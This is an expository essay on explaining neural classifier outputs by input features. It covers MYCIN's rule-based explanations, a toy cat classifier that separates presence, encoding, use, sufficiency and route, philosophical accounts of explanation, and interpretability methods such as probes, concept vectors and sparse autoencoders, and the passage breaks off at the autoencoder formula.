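# Explaining a classifier's output by the features of its input

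## What it means to explain a classifier's output by features

A classifier is a function that assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels. For example, it may label a photograph "cat" or "not cat", a film review "positive" or "negative", or a loan application "approve" or "deny". Many classifiers are neural networks, which are programs trained on examples rather than programmed with hand-written rules. People usually explain why a network gave a particular label by naming features of the input, such as the whiskers and pointed ears in a photograph it labelled "cat". An explanation of this kind is called a feature explanation and has the general form "output O because input I has features F1 to Fn".

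Explaining a classifier's output by the features of its input is older than today's neural networks. For some earlier programs, such an explanation literally described what the program did. For a trained network, it may or may not describe what happened inside, even if it sounds as if it does.

### From input to label

A network receives its input as a list of numbers. For a photograph, these are the brightness values of the pixels. For a text, software splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and converts each token into numbers. For a loan application, the numbers might be income, debts and years at the current address.

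The network then does arithmetic on the list, layer by layer. Barratt (2017), in *InterpNET*, writes out a small network in full:

y = softmax(W₁ relu(W₂x + b₂) + b₁)

The formula works from the inside out, starting with the input numbers x. Each unit in the first layer multiplies them by its own weights (a row of the table W₂), adds up the products and adds an offset from b₂. The function relu then replaces any negative result with zero. For example, if a unit has two inputs, weights of 2 and −1 and an offset of −0.5, inputs of 0.9 and 0.2 give 1.8 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 1.1, which relu leaves unchanged. Swapping the two inputs gives −1.0, so the unit outputs 0. A further set of weights and offsets, W₁ and b₁, turns the first layer's outputs into one score for each label, and softmax converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for "cat", "dog" and "bird" become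 roughly 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier picks the label with the highest number, which here is "cat".

The network's activations are the numbers it computes while processing one input. Barratt counts the input itself and the final output as activations too.

The weights come from training. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) describe the usual process, in which developers collect a large set of images labeled by category and the network produces a score for every category. The right category should score highest, which is unlikely at the start, so training adjusts the weights until it mostly does. Developers don't tell the network which features to use, such as whiskers for cats.

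### Feature explanations for an image, a text and a loan

Qi, Khorram and Li (2017), in *Embedding Deep Networks into Visual Explanations*, observe that the explanations people like best have the form "A is something because of B, C, and D". They give the example "this is a bird because it has feathers, wings and a beak". They like this form because it is short and because B, C and D are concepts that a person understands. A network's output has neither quality, since it combines the outputs of thousands of neurons in dozens of layers.

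Their remedy was a small extra module that compresses one layer of the network into a handful of numbers, whose weighted sum approximates the network's original score. For a photograph of a European goldfinch, two of these numbers accounted for most of the score, contributing about 63 and 15. The module also produced a heat map for each number, showing the part of the picture it responded to. People looked at the heat maps and supplied the phrases "golden feather" and "red forehead". The explanation "goldfinch because of the golden feathers and the red forehead" therefore combines measured contributions with a human interpretation of the heat maps. That interpretation may well be correct, but the module's ability to approximate the score does not show that it is.

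Features are easier to name in text. If a classifier labels a film review "negative" and the explanation is that the review contains the words "dull" and "overlong", anyone can find those words on the page. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) uses two forms of such an explanation. An attribution gives every feature a number for its share in the output. A rationale picks out a set of features, usually those with the highest attributions. "Dull and overlong" is a rationale, as are most explanations people give in conversation.

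A US lender that turns down a loan applicant must by law state the principal reasons. Shanklin and colleagues trace this duty to 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and it survived a 2026 revision of the implementing rule. Under the official interpretation, published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", but the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, the notice can list "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. The CFPB considers more than four reasons unlikely to help.

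The word "feature" has different meanings in these examples. The applicant's income and the word "dull" are input variables, the separate items that the network receives. A red forehead is a property of the picture that a person can describe, and it depends on many pixels at once. The numbers in Qi and colleagues' module are closer to internal features, which are patterns in the activations that researchers take to stand for a property. An internal feature can be the activity of a single unit, but often it is a direction in activation space, meaning a weighted combination of many units. Researchers disagree about which patterns count as features. Writers also switch freely between these senses of the word. Barratt uses "features" both for a bird's white belly and brown back and for the 8,192 numbers that one network extracts from the bird's photograph.

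### When the explanation was the program

In the 1970s a group at Stanford built MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on infectious diseases. It was an expert system, meaning that it stored specialists' knowledge explicitly, as hundreds of if-then rules. Under one rule, if an organism was Gram-negative (a result of a laboratory staining test) and round, there was "strongly suggestive evidence", 0.8 on MYCIN's scale of certainty, that it was Neisseria.

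*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how doctors could get reasons from MYCIN, a program that gathered facts through questions. Instead of answering a question, a doctor could type WHY, meaning "why do you want to know?" In one consultation, the question was whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital, and typing WHY brought up the rule that MYCIN was trying. The printout listed three conditions that already held: the organism was Gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to live with or without oxygen. It then gave the condition still open, that the infection did not come from the hospital, and the bacterial family the rule would point to if that condition also held.

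The HOW command explained conclusions that MYCIN had already reached. When the doctor used it to ask about the conclusion on oxygen, the program cited Rule 027. For the Gram stain, it printed "You said so" and the number of the question. After the consultation, the doctor could also ask how MYCIN had concluded that the organism was E. coli. The answer listed three rules with the running total after each (0.47, 0.55 and 0.74), then the doctor's earlier suggestion, at a certainty of 0.3. MYCIN could print these explanations because it kept a record of every goal it had pursued and every rule it had tried, including which rules failed and why.

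Here a feature explanation was literally true, because the program stored "Gram-negative" as a separate item, that item appeared by name in a rule, and the firing of that rule raised the certainty of the conclusion. The explanations from the WHY command were likewise the program's own rules, translated into English. According to the chapter *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the command began as a debugging aid called RULE, which Edward Shortliffe added so that the developers could see the current rule in Lisp, the project's programming language. The group noticed that an English version would partly justify the program's question to a doctor. Randall Davis later extended the command and renamed it WHY.

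Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, tried to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules and found that they still explained little. One rule was not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to a child under eight. The drug settles in developing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, but MYCIN had no record of that reason. It also could not justify the order of its questions, which often depended only on the order in which people had entered the rules. Its printouts accurately reported what the program had done, but they did not answer the separate question of why a rule was good medicine.

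### Separating the explanation from the reasoning

By the end of the 1980s, some researchers had concluded that reading back the rules was the wrong approach for most users. Wick and Thompson (1992), in *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, argued that a trace of the detailed steps suits the engineers who maintain a system far better than the people who consult it. They thought an effective explanation often has to reorganise the actual reasoning substantially and add further knowledge of the subject. Explaining then becomes a separate problem to solve after the original one.

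Wick (1994), in *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, distinguishes the line of reasoning, which is the path the expert system followed, from the line of explanation, which is the path the explaining process presents by "reconstructing plausible connections" between the parts of the reasoning it has observed. Lacave and Diez (2004), in *A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems*, describe the prototype, REX. The expert system supplies clues about its reasoning, a filter selects which ones to pass on, a separate module builds a justification from its own domain knowledge, and a final module translates the result into English. Wick also suggests that if the system's strategy is too complicated for a user to follow, the explanation could present a second, more understandable approach instead.

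Wick defends this by arguing that human experts do the same: they remember only part of how they solved a problem, and when asked, they fill the gaps from the textbook. That seems true of people, and it may be what one wants from a teacher. But unlike MYCIN's printouts, a reconstructed explanation can be clear and medically sound yet wrong about what the program did. How much this matters depends on the explanation's purpose. Wallis and Shortliffe, in *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, list four: finding errors in the system, assuring users that its reasoning is logical, persuading them to accept unexpected advice, and teaching them. A reconstruction could teach very well but be useless, or even misleading, to someone looking for an error in the program.

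An inaccurate reconstruction did limited harm in an expert system, because anyone who doubted it could print a readable trace of the system's reasoning and compare the two.

A trained network offers no such comparison, since it has no list of rules to read back. *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) points out that revealing all of a network's parameters and operations always gives a perfectly complete explanation of it. For ResNet, a popular image classifier, a trace of this kind would contain about 50 million learned parameters and about 10 billion arithmetic operations for a single picture. MYCIN's trace contained Gram stains because its rules did, but ResNet's consists of multiplications and additions that are not labelled with features such as "whiskers".

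When someone says that a network answered "cat" because of the whiskers, there is no readable record of the network's reasoning to check this explanation against. The explanation may be true, but finding out involves identifying all the claims contained in "because": that the whiskers are there, that the network detects them, that this affects the output, that the named features determine the output, and that the network gets from them to the label by the steps the explanation implies.

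### A toy classifier

A toy classifier, small enough to check by eye, takes three yes/no features: W (the picture shows whiskers), E (it shows pointed ears) and B (it has an indoor background). It outputs "cat" when at least two of the three are present (W + E + B ≥ 2, with 1 for yes and 0 for no) and "not cat" otherwise. The table lists all eight possible inputs, each with a picture that would fit.

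| W | E | B | Features present | Output | A picture that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | cat | a cat on a sofa |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | cat | a fox in a field |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | cat | a hamster in a living room |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | cat | a toy fox without whiskers, on a shelf |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | not cat | a seal on a beach |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | not cat | a hedge in the shape of a fox |
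| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | not cat | an armchair |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | not cat | a tree in a park |

The classifier outputs "cat" for the input in the top row, where W, E and B are all present. We will test the familiar explanation that it does so because of the whiskers and the pointed ears.

This is a poor cat detector. It labels foxes and hamsters as cats, and it would reject a Scottish Fold, a breed with folded ears, if the cat were outdoors. The example still works, because an explanation of the output has to be right about the classifier, even if the classifier is wrong about cats. The example includes the indoor background because people mostly photograph their cats at home, so a network trained on those pictures could easily come to rely on the room. The familiar explanation leaves out B, although B was present and the rule counts it the same way as the whiskers.

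In the toy example, W, E and B are both input variables and properties, because the classifier receives "has whiskers" as a ready-made yes or no. A network that classifies photographs receives pixels, and would have to detect the whiskers from those. The table contains no internal features, because it gives only the answer for each of the eight inputs, not how a program computes it. One program might count the features and another might look up the answer in a stored list, and both would produce this table.

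## The separate claims inside one "because"

Someone who says that a network labelled a photograph of a cat on a sofa "cat" because of the whiskers and pointed ears may be making up to five claims. The table lists each claim with an observation that would count against it.

| Claim | What it asserts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | The picture shows whiskers and pointed ears. | The "whiskers" turn out to be scratches on the print. |
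| Encoding | The network registers the whiskers and the ears in its activations. | Painting them out leaves every activation after the input layer unchanged. |
| Use | What the network registers about them affects its output. | Researchers erase that information from the activations and the output stays the same. |
| Sufficiency | Whiskers and pointed ears settle the output, whatever else is in the picture. | Another picture has both, and the network labels it "not cat". |
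| Route | The network gets from the whiskers and ears to "cat" by the steps the explanation implies. | One of those steps is missing, or does something else. |

Anyone can check presence by looking at the picture. Encoding, use and route are claims about the inside of the network. Sufficiency is a claim about all other inputs that share the named features, so one exception refutes it, but confirming it means covering the whole range of those inputs. The explainer has to specify that range, because whiskers and pointed ears might determine the label for every photograph of an animal but not for every possible arrangement of pixels.

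The claim that a classifier used a feature also needs to be stated more exactly. In the toy table, the cat on the sofa has three features. Removing only the whiskers leaves two, and the label is still "cat". Removing the ears as well changes it to "not cat". In a program that counts features, removing the whiskers alone still lowers the score from 3 to 2. Whether the whiskers "affected the output" therefore depends on whether "output" means the label or the score, and on whether the whiskers are removed alone or with the ears.

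The claim about route is the vaguest, because people rarely spell out the steps they have in mind. "Negative because of the word 'dull'" suggests that the network treats the word as a criticism. Someone who sees one highlighted sentence in a review will probably assume that the network first picked out that sentence and then based its judgment on it. These claims are not definite enough to test until the explainer states the steps.

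### Which claims entail which

The route claim implies both the encoding claim and the use claim, because a series of steps can't lead from the registered whiskers to the label unless the network registered them and they had some effect. The use claim also implies the encoding claim, because the whiskers can't affect the label unless the network registered them.

A network can encode a feature that is absent from the input. For example, a network that normally detects whiskers can respond in the same way to a few stalks of dry grass. Its "whisker" activations may then produce the label "cat" for a picture without whiskers. The explanation "because of the whiskers" would be false of the picture, even though it comes close to describing what happened inside the network.

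A feature can also be present in an image without the network encoding it. Suppose an app shrinks every photograph to 32 by 32 pixels before passing it to the network. The whiskers are visible in the original but not in the small version, so the network must have based its answer of "cat" on something else.

A network can also represent a feature without using it. Suppose developers train a network to count whiskers, then keep its early layers and add a new final step that chooses between "cat" and "not cat". One unit's activation still rises with the number of whiskers, but the new step multiplies that activation by zero.

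If the toy classifier works by counting, it uses whiskers even though they aren't sufficient for the output "cat". Whiskers supply one of the two points that make it label the hamster in the living room "cat", but it labels the seal on the beach "not cat" even though the seal also has whiskers.

The claim about route can be false even when the other four claims are true. Imagine a network that labels every film review containing the word "dull" as negative. In the training reviews, only one critic used the word, and that critic disliked every film. The network goes from the word to an internal feature that stands for this critic, and from there to "negative". It would label "never dull for a moment" as negative too. The word is present, the network registers it and uses it, and the word settles the label, but people who assume that the network treats "dull" as a criticism are wrong about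 the route.

A feature can be sufficient for an output even if the classifier doesn't use it. Suppose a program labels whole numbers "even" or "odd" by reading the last binary digit, and someone explains its label for 12 by saying that 12 is divisible by four. Divisibility by four is sufficient, because every number divisible by four gets the label "even". But checking for it requires the last two binary digits, and the program reads only one. The program relies on evenness, which every number divisible by four also has. Similarly, if a broken classifier outputs "cat" for every input, any feature is sufficient for that output, although the classifier uses no features.

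Correlated features also matter in practice. *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Baum et al., 2022) describes a hypothetical hiring system that discriminates against a Black applicant through a learned combination of her university, hobbies and zip code. If that combination picked out Black applicants perfectly, being Black would be sufficient for rejection even if race were not an input variable. Whether the network would then have registered race, or only three features correlated with it, depends on what counts as registering a property.

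Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, draw similar distinctions from neuroscience. They separate information that a system merely represents from information that it uses, and whether a component matters from what it does. They treat how the components work together as a further question. In one of their examples, a zebra finch's singing breaks down at once when experimenters suddenly silence a certain song region of its brain, but recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing disrupts other circuits downstream, so the breakdown does not show what the region itself contributes.

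Tests on artificial networks can mislead in the opposite direction. When researchers switch off one component of a language model, later components partly compensate, by an amount that varies from input to input. An unchanged output is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the model didn't use the component.

### Contributing to the output and settling it

"Because" has a weak and a strong reading. On the weak reading, the features contributed to the output, which means that they were present in the input and that the classifier encoded and used them. The strong reading adds that the features were sufficient for the output. Either reading may also include a claim about the route by which the features affected the output.

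Everyday explanations don't make clear which claim is meant. "We declined your application because of your debts" may mean that the debts counted against the applicant, or that the lender declines everyone with debts of that size, whatever they earn. The difference matters to an applicant who is wondering whether a higher income would help. The notices that US lenders must send require only the first, weaker reading, since they list factors that the lender considered or scored. Neither reading implies that the applicant would have got the loan without the debts, because their low income alone might have led the lender to decline.

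For the cat on the sofa, the toy table shows that whiskers and pointed ears are together sufficient for the output "cat", because both rows with that pair have that output, one with the indoor background and one without. Whiskers alone are not sufficient. The table can't show the route the classifier took to its output, because it lists only the output for each combination of features.

Both readings have similar formal definitions. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020) defines a sufficient reason as a minimal set of the input's features that guarantees the decision. This definition requires presence and sufficiency but does not cover what happens inside the classifier. *Explaining Image Classifiers* (2024) distinguishes an actual cause from a sufficient cause. In its example, two arsonists drop matches and a forest burns down. Saving the forest would have meant changing what both of them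 did, so the two matches together are the actual cause. A sufficient cause must include at least one part of an actual cause. For the classifier stuck on "cat", no change to the picture would alter the output, so nothing in the picture is an actual cause, and therefore nothing in it is a sufficient cause either.

### Explanation as deduction

Philosophers of science disagreed about what "because" means long before anyone applied the word to neural networks. In the 1940s Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed that explaining an event means deducing it from particular facts and at least one general law. *What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020) illustrates this deductive model with a steel ball that moves across a table. The movement is deduced from the law that magnetic fields attract all ferrous metals and the fact that someone has brought a magnet close.

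A feature explanation has the facts but lacks the law. With the law put in, the explanation of the cat picture becomes:

- Law: the classifier labels every picture with whiskers and pointed ears "cat".
- Fact: this picture has whiskers and pointed ears.
- Conclusion: the classifier labels this picture "cat".

In Hempel's model, the fact is the presence claim and the law is the sufficiency claim. The model therefore requires sufficiency, but it doesn't require any claim about encoding, use or route. The law is true for the toy classifier.

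The deduction would still be valid if the law covered only pictures taken on a Tuesday and the facts included the day. Irrelevant premises like this are an old problem for Hempel's model, and the usual example is salt that dissolves after someone has put a hex on it. Erasmus and colleagues reply that an explanation with an irrelevant premise is worse but still an explanation. That is a large concession for a feature explanation, which names features in order to pick out the ones that mattered.

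In their own application of the model, Erasmus and colleagues use an 18-layer network that sorts mammograms by the density of the breast tissue. In a hospital, it agreed with expert assessments 90% of the time. The law-like premises are the network's weights and connections and the rule that the most probable category wins. The facts are the numbers that make up one image, rather than features such as whiskers. The category follows from these by deduction. Erasmus and colleagues conclude that networks are explainable however complex they are, because a longer deduction is still a deduction. They think complexity makes explanations harder to understand, and they use the word "interpretation" for the separate process of turning one explanation into another that people can follow more easily.

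Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, denies that this is a Hempelian explanation, because Hempel required general laws and a description of a trained network only lists particular facts about that network's weights. The objection is only partly convincing. A rule about one program is hardly a law of nature, but the weights fix an output for every possible input, which is more than a summary of past cases. Páez also argues that nobody can verify the weights in the hidden layers. That seems wrong, since anyone who has the model's file can read them.

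Páez also raises a more serious problem for feature explanations. A bank may train a network on income, age and credit history, but there may be no law without exceptions that connects a type of feature with a decision. Without such a law, the decision cannot be deduced from the features, and only the weak reading can be true.

Prasetya, in *ANNs and Unifying Explanations*, accepts what Erasmus and colleagues say about Hempel's model but objects that they left out a rival account, Philip Kitcher's. Kitcher holds that a good explanation derives a wide range of phenomena from a few patterns of argument, as Newtonian mechanics does for planets, projectiles and tides, so complexity counts directly against an explanation. Explaining the mammogram network takes a huge number of premises, and all the conclusions are about breast tissue, so Prasetya concludes that the network is not explainable in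 Kitcher's sense. Prasetya suggests asking in what sense AI systems are explainable, rather than whether they are.

Feature explanations appeal to people for much the same reason that Newton's laws appealed to Kitcher. "Whiskers and pointed ears make it a cat" covers thousands of pictures with a single premise. But for a trained network, that premise will probably have exceptions. Deducing the output from the network's weights avoids them, but the deduction is far too long to follow.

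### Having a reason and acting on it

Hempel's model leaves open whether the features made any difference, and philosophers ask a similar question about people. In a 1963 essay, reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), Donald Davidson pointed out that someone can have a good reason to do something, and do it, but for a different reason. In one of his examples, a driver approaching a turn knows that he ought to signal and that raising his arm is the way to do it, and he raises his arm. His knowledge gives him a reason to raise it, but doesn't show that he raised it for that reason, since he might have been waving to a friend.

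Davidson's solution was that the reason a person acts on is a cause of the action. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the dominant position is that explanations by reasons are somehow causal. For a classifier, the corresponding mistake is to go from "the picture has pointed ears, and pointed ears are good evidence of a cat" to "the network said cat because of the ears". The premises may justify the label, but the conclusion also requires that the network encode the ears and use that information to produce the label. People are especially likely to make this mistake when the label is correct and they would have cited the same features themselves.

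The same essay contains a parallel to the difference between a feature's presence and its encoding. Davidson wrote that your stepping on my toes explains my stepping on yours only if I believe you did it, and that this belief explains my action even if it is false. Similarly, when a network registers dry grass as whiskers, that encoding can explain its output even though no whiskers are present.

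Being a cause is not enough either, as Davidson acknowledged in a footnote to the same essay. Speaks (2004), in lecture notes on the 1963 essay, quotes an example from Davidson's later work. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and knows that loosening his grip would do it. This thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens, although he never chose to let go. His want and belief caused the movement, but by the wrong causal path. Similarly, the word "dull" in the invented film reviews affects the label by a path that nobody had in mind.

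The comparison has limits, because a driver has beliefs and wants, and a cat classifier probably has neither. Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, argues that to judge whether an automated decision is justified, it is often enough to explain the system as if it had beliefs and goals, so long as the explanation fits its behaviour. Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, rejects this and the similar position of Baum and colleagues. A reason explanation shows what made a decision seem good from the decider's own point of view, so it assumes a decider with recognisable concerns. Graff thinks that causal explanation suits classifiers better, and that talk of reasons may lead users to rely on classifiers too much. Graff seems right about feature explanations, since all five claims can be true of a system that has no point of view, and a justification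 that merely fits the system's behaviour doesn't prove that the system encodes a feature or uses it.

### Levels of evidence about internal features

Researchers who look inside networks have ranked the kinds of claims their results can support. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a language model that refuses harmful requests. If researchers can predict refusals from the activations of one layer, they have shown that refusal is decodable there, but not that the layer computes it. If changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, they have shown an effect under the conditions they tested, but not that they have found *the* refusal mechanism. Whether a change would have made the model refuse one particular prompt is a further question, and the answer may not carry over to other prompts. A feature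 explanation is about one input, so it belongs with this last kind of question.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a finer scale with six levels. It defines a decoder as any procedure that reads a feature's value from the activations.

| Level in Shi and colleagues | What researchers have to show | Nearest of the five claims |
|---|---|---|
| L1, representation | Some decoder predicts the feature better than a predictor that ignores the activations. | Encoding |
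| L2, accessibility | A decoder of a stated kind recovers the feature to a stated accuracy. | Encoding, to a fixed standard |
| L3, identification | A method finds the direction in activation space that stands for the feature. | None exactly; it locates what does the encoding |
| L4, functional substitution | Rebuilding the activations from the features preserves the model's behaviour. | Sufficiency, but of all the internal features together |
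| L5, causal deployment | Intervening on the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway. | Use, and part of route |
| L6, mechanistic faithfulness | The account predicts the results of changes that nobody used in building it. | Route |

Shi and colleagues call these levels "evidential commitments" and deny that they form a general chain of implications. Researchers may be able to read a feature's value without identifying its direction, which gives L2 without L3. A substitute may preserve the model's behaviour while computing it differently, which gives L4 without L6. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey of one popular method for finding internal features, warns that successfully changing a model's behaviour need not confirm an interpretation of what the unmodified model does.

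Presence has no counterpart on the scale, because all six levels concern what happens inside the network. The levels for encoding also differ from the encoding claim, because they rest on averages over many inputs. A small example from Shi and colleagues, adapted here to whiskers and ears, shows the difference. Suppose a layer stores both features in a single number, h = W − E. Whiskers alone give 1, ears alone give −1, and a picture with neither gives 0. A decoder can take a positive number to mean whiskers and a negative number to mean ears. If each feature occurs independently in one picture in a hundred, this decoder scores about 0.99 for each feature, where 1 is perfect recovery and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. A decoder that can only multiply h by one constant and add another never scores above 0.5, so a poor result from a simple decoder does not prove that the feature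 is missing.

But a picture with both whiskers and ears also gives h = 0. Although the layer registers each feature almost perfectly on average, it has the same value for the cat on the sofa as for a tree in a park.

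## What counts as a feature, and whether the network registers it

When a network registers whiskers, "feature" can mean either the whiskers or the activation pattern that represents them. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) use terms from philosophy to distinguish the two, calling the represented property the *content* and the activation pattern the *vehicle*.

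Researchers define internal features differently, according to *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024). Some count any function of the input as a feature, and others count only properties that people can interpret. Wattenberg and Viégas think of a feature as a unit of data that is useful for later computation. Under this definition, a feature can describe the input ("apple"), belong to intermediate processing ("food and hunger"), or describe the coming output ("reach arm"). A unit that is active for every picture of a cat may therefore stand for the label the network is about to give. Citing it as an explanation would come close to saying that the network answered "cat" because it was about to answer "cat".

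Every move from one sense of "feature" to another loses information. A list of important pixels doesn't show which property of those pixels mattered. An internal feature has no name until a person gives it one, and that name may be too broad or too narrow.

Heat maps show the first of these losses clearly. Suppose a heat map for the cat on the sofa is bright over the ears. That region contains a pointed outline, but also fur, a patch of pink skin and a sharp contrast with the sofa. The map gives only the location, and the viewer supplies "pointed ears", as people supplied "red forehead" for the goldfinch. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) makes the same complaint about methods that score pixels, because people want to know whether the concept "glass" or "paper" mattered. Answering that question requires pictures that have some of the candidate properties without the others.

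### Texture or shape

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues used style transfer, a technique that repaints one image with the surface patterns of another, to make hybrids such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They showed these to people and to convolutional networks (CNNs), a standard type of image network, trained on the photo collection ImageNet. For the cat with elephant skin, the network ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" 63.9%, "indri" (a lemur) 26.4% and "black swan" 9.6%. People mostly classified the pictures by shape. When Geirhos and colleagues trained the same architecture on a stylized version of ImageNet, it learned to classify by shape too.

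If networks generally classify images by texture, the explanation "cat because of the pointed ears" will often be wrong even when the heat map highlights the ears, because the network used the texture of the fur there rather than the shape of the ears.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025), Burgert, Stoll and colleagues found three faults in the hybrid test. The "texture" also carried colour and fragments of outline. It covered the background as well as the animal, so it took up more of the picture than the shape did. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape.

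In their own test, they removed or disrupted one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They used 800 photographs in 16 categories and showed each one to people for a fifth of a second. They cut each picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the squares to disrupt the overall shape, and used a 6-by-6 grid to disrupt local shape, meaning the shape of parts. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly keeps edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale. The table gives the share of the original accuracy that remained.

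| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP, trained on images with text | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Local shape mattered most for all four, and far more for the basic ResNet-50 than for people. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs have no inherent bias towards texture. They also found that networks trained on aerial and satellite images relied more on texture, and those trained on medical images relied more on colour.

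The two experiments conflict less than their titles suggest, because a classifier can favor texture whenever it conflicts with shape and still recognize ordinary photographs without texture. For example, a classifier might give each animal 3 points if its texture is present and 2 points if its shape is. It would label a cat with elephant skin "elephant", by 3 points to 2. It would still label an ordinary cat photograph "cat" after the texture was removed, by 2 points to 0.

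ResNet-50 did label the hybrid an elephant, but the new results overturn the general conclusion that CNNs recognise ordinary photographs mainly by texture. The 28% also needs some caution because, as Burgert and colleagues acknowledge, shuffled squares create artificial edges that could themselves confuse a network. "Texture" and "shape" also overlap more than the argument allows, since a tuft of fur is a texture from a distance and a set of small shapes close up.

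### Patterns that people cannot see

People can see both texture and shape, but networks apparently also learn some features that people can't see. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, often too slightly for people to notice, so that a network misclassifies it. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) attribute such errors to "non-robust features", which are patterns that predict the label well but that a tiny change can destroy. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), which disputes their theory, describes these patterns as noise-like and meaningless to humans.

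Ilyas and colleagues trained new networks on pictures that look mislabelled to people. For example, they altered a photograph of a dog imperceptibly until a network classified it as a cat, then labelled it "cat". The new networks still classified ordinary photographs well. They must have learned to recognise cats from the imperceptible alterations, since the pictures visibly showed dogs. In a second experiment, the researchers removed the non-robust features from the training pictures. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) reports that the resulting networks were harder to fool but less accurate on natural images.

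This complicates the presence claim, because nobody can check for a non-robust feature by looking at the picture. An explanation that mentions only whiskers and ears may be right about both and still omit another pattern in the picture that the network registers.

It is less clear how foreign these patterns are to human perception. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some look meaningless alone but are entangled with visible features, while others are artifacts of the dataset. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) adds that some adversarial examples exploit weaknesses in one network's weights rather than predictive patterns. Without the retraining experiment, a successful attack is therefore weak evidence that the network has learned anything useful that people can't see.

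### Probes

The most direct test of encoding is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from the network's activations. To test for whiskers, researchers collect pictures and label each one as having whiskers or not. They run the pictures through the network and record the activations of one layer. They train the probe, usually a weighted sum with a threshold, to predict the labels from those activations, and test it on new pictures. If it does better than a guess that ignores the activations, the layer carries information about whiskers.

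A probe can predict a feature from what a network stores even when nothing stored there stands for that feature in particular. Suppose the toy classifier stores only the count W + E + B. A probe that predicts whiskers when the count is at least 2 is right for six of the eight inputs, compared with four for guessing. It fails only on the toy fox without whiskers and the seal. But the same probe predicts pointed ears and the indoor background with the same 75% accuracy, because the count doesn't distinguish between the three features.

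A probe can also succeed on a network that has learned nothing. Shi and colleagues describe a study of networks trained on transcripts of chess games. Probes for castling rights scored 0.89 even on a network with random weights, because castling rights correlate with the move number and with the form of the transcript. A probe's result is therefore stronger evidence that a network has learned a feature when the same probe does much worse on an untrained copy of the network.

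Even sound evidence that a network registers a feature doesn't show that the network uses it. Researchers have found single neurons in language models that detect French text. Deleting one such neuron increased the prediction error on French by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in a model with 6.9 billion, so the larger model barely depends on the neuron deleted from it.

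Wattenberg and Viégas explain how the best direction for predicting a model's behaviour could differ from the best direction for changing it. Suppose one layer applies a transformation A to each word's activations and adds the result to the next word's. If the direction v represents toxic content in a word, then Av represents it in the next word's activations. A probe trained only on harmless final words would find Av, because the toxic word before them adds that direction to their activations. But the next layer might rely mostly on v, so removing Av would do little. The example is hypothetical, but Wattenberg and Viégas cite several reports of such mismatches in real models.

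### Concept vectors

Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) starts as probing does, then measures how sensitive the output is to a concept. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) illustrates the first step with stripes. An analyst runs photographs of striped objects and a set of random photographs through the network, then trains a linear classifier to separate their activations at one layer. The concept vector is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the striped side.

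The second half measures how much the score for a label, say "zebra", changes when the activations move a small step along that vector. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) describes a version that averages this sensitivity over all the pictures the network labels "zebra". A statistical test then compares the average with the one obtained from random images, because almost any direction will have some effect.

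A positive result shows that moving along a direction that separates striped photographs from random ones also tends to raise the "zebra" score. This is more than a probe can show, but it is an average over many pictures, so it doesn't establish that stripes mattered in any particular picture. The analyst's choice of photographs also defines the concept. If most of the photographs for "whiskers" show cats in living rooms, the vector labelled "whiskers" may point towards living rooms.

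### Sparse autoencoders

Probes and concept vectors only test properties that someone has thought of. A sparse autoencoder proposes features without such a list. It also addresses the problem that a layer may store more features than it has units, so that single units respond to several unrelated things. The autoencoder is a second, smaller network that researchers train on the activations h of one layer:

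z = σ(Uh + b),  ĥ = Dz + c

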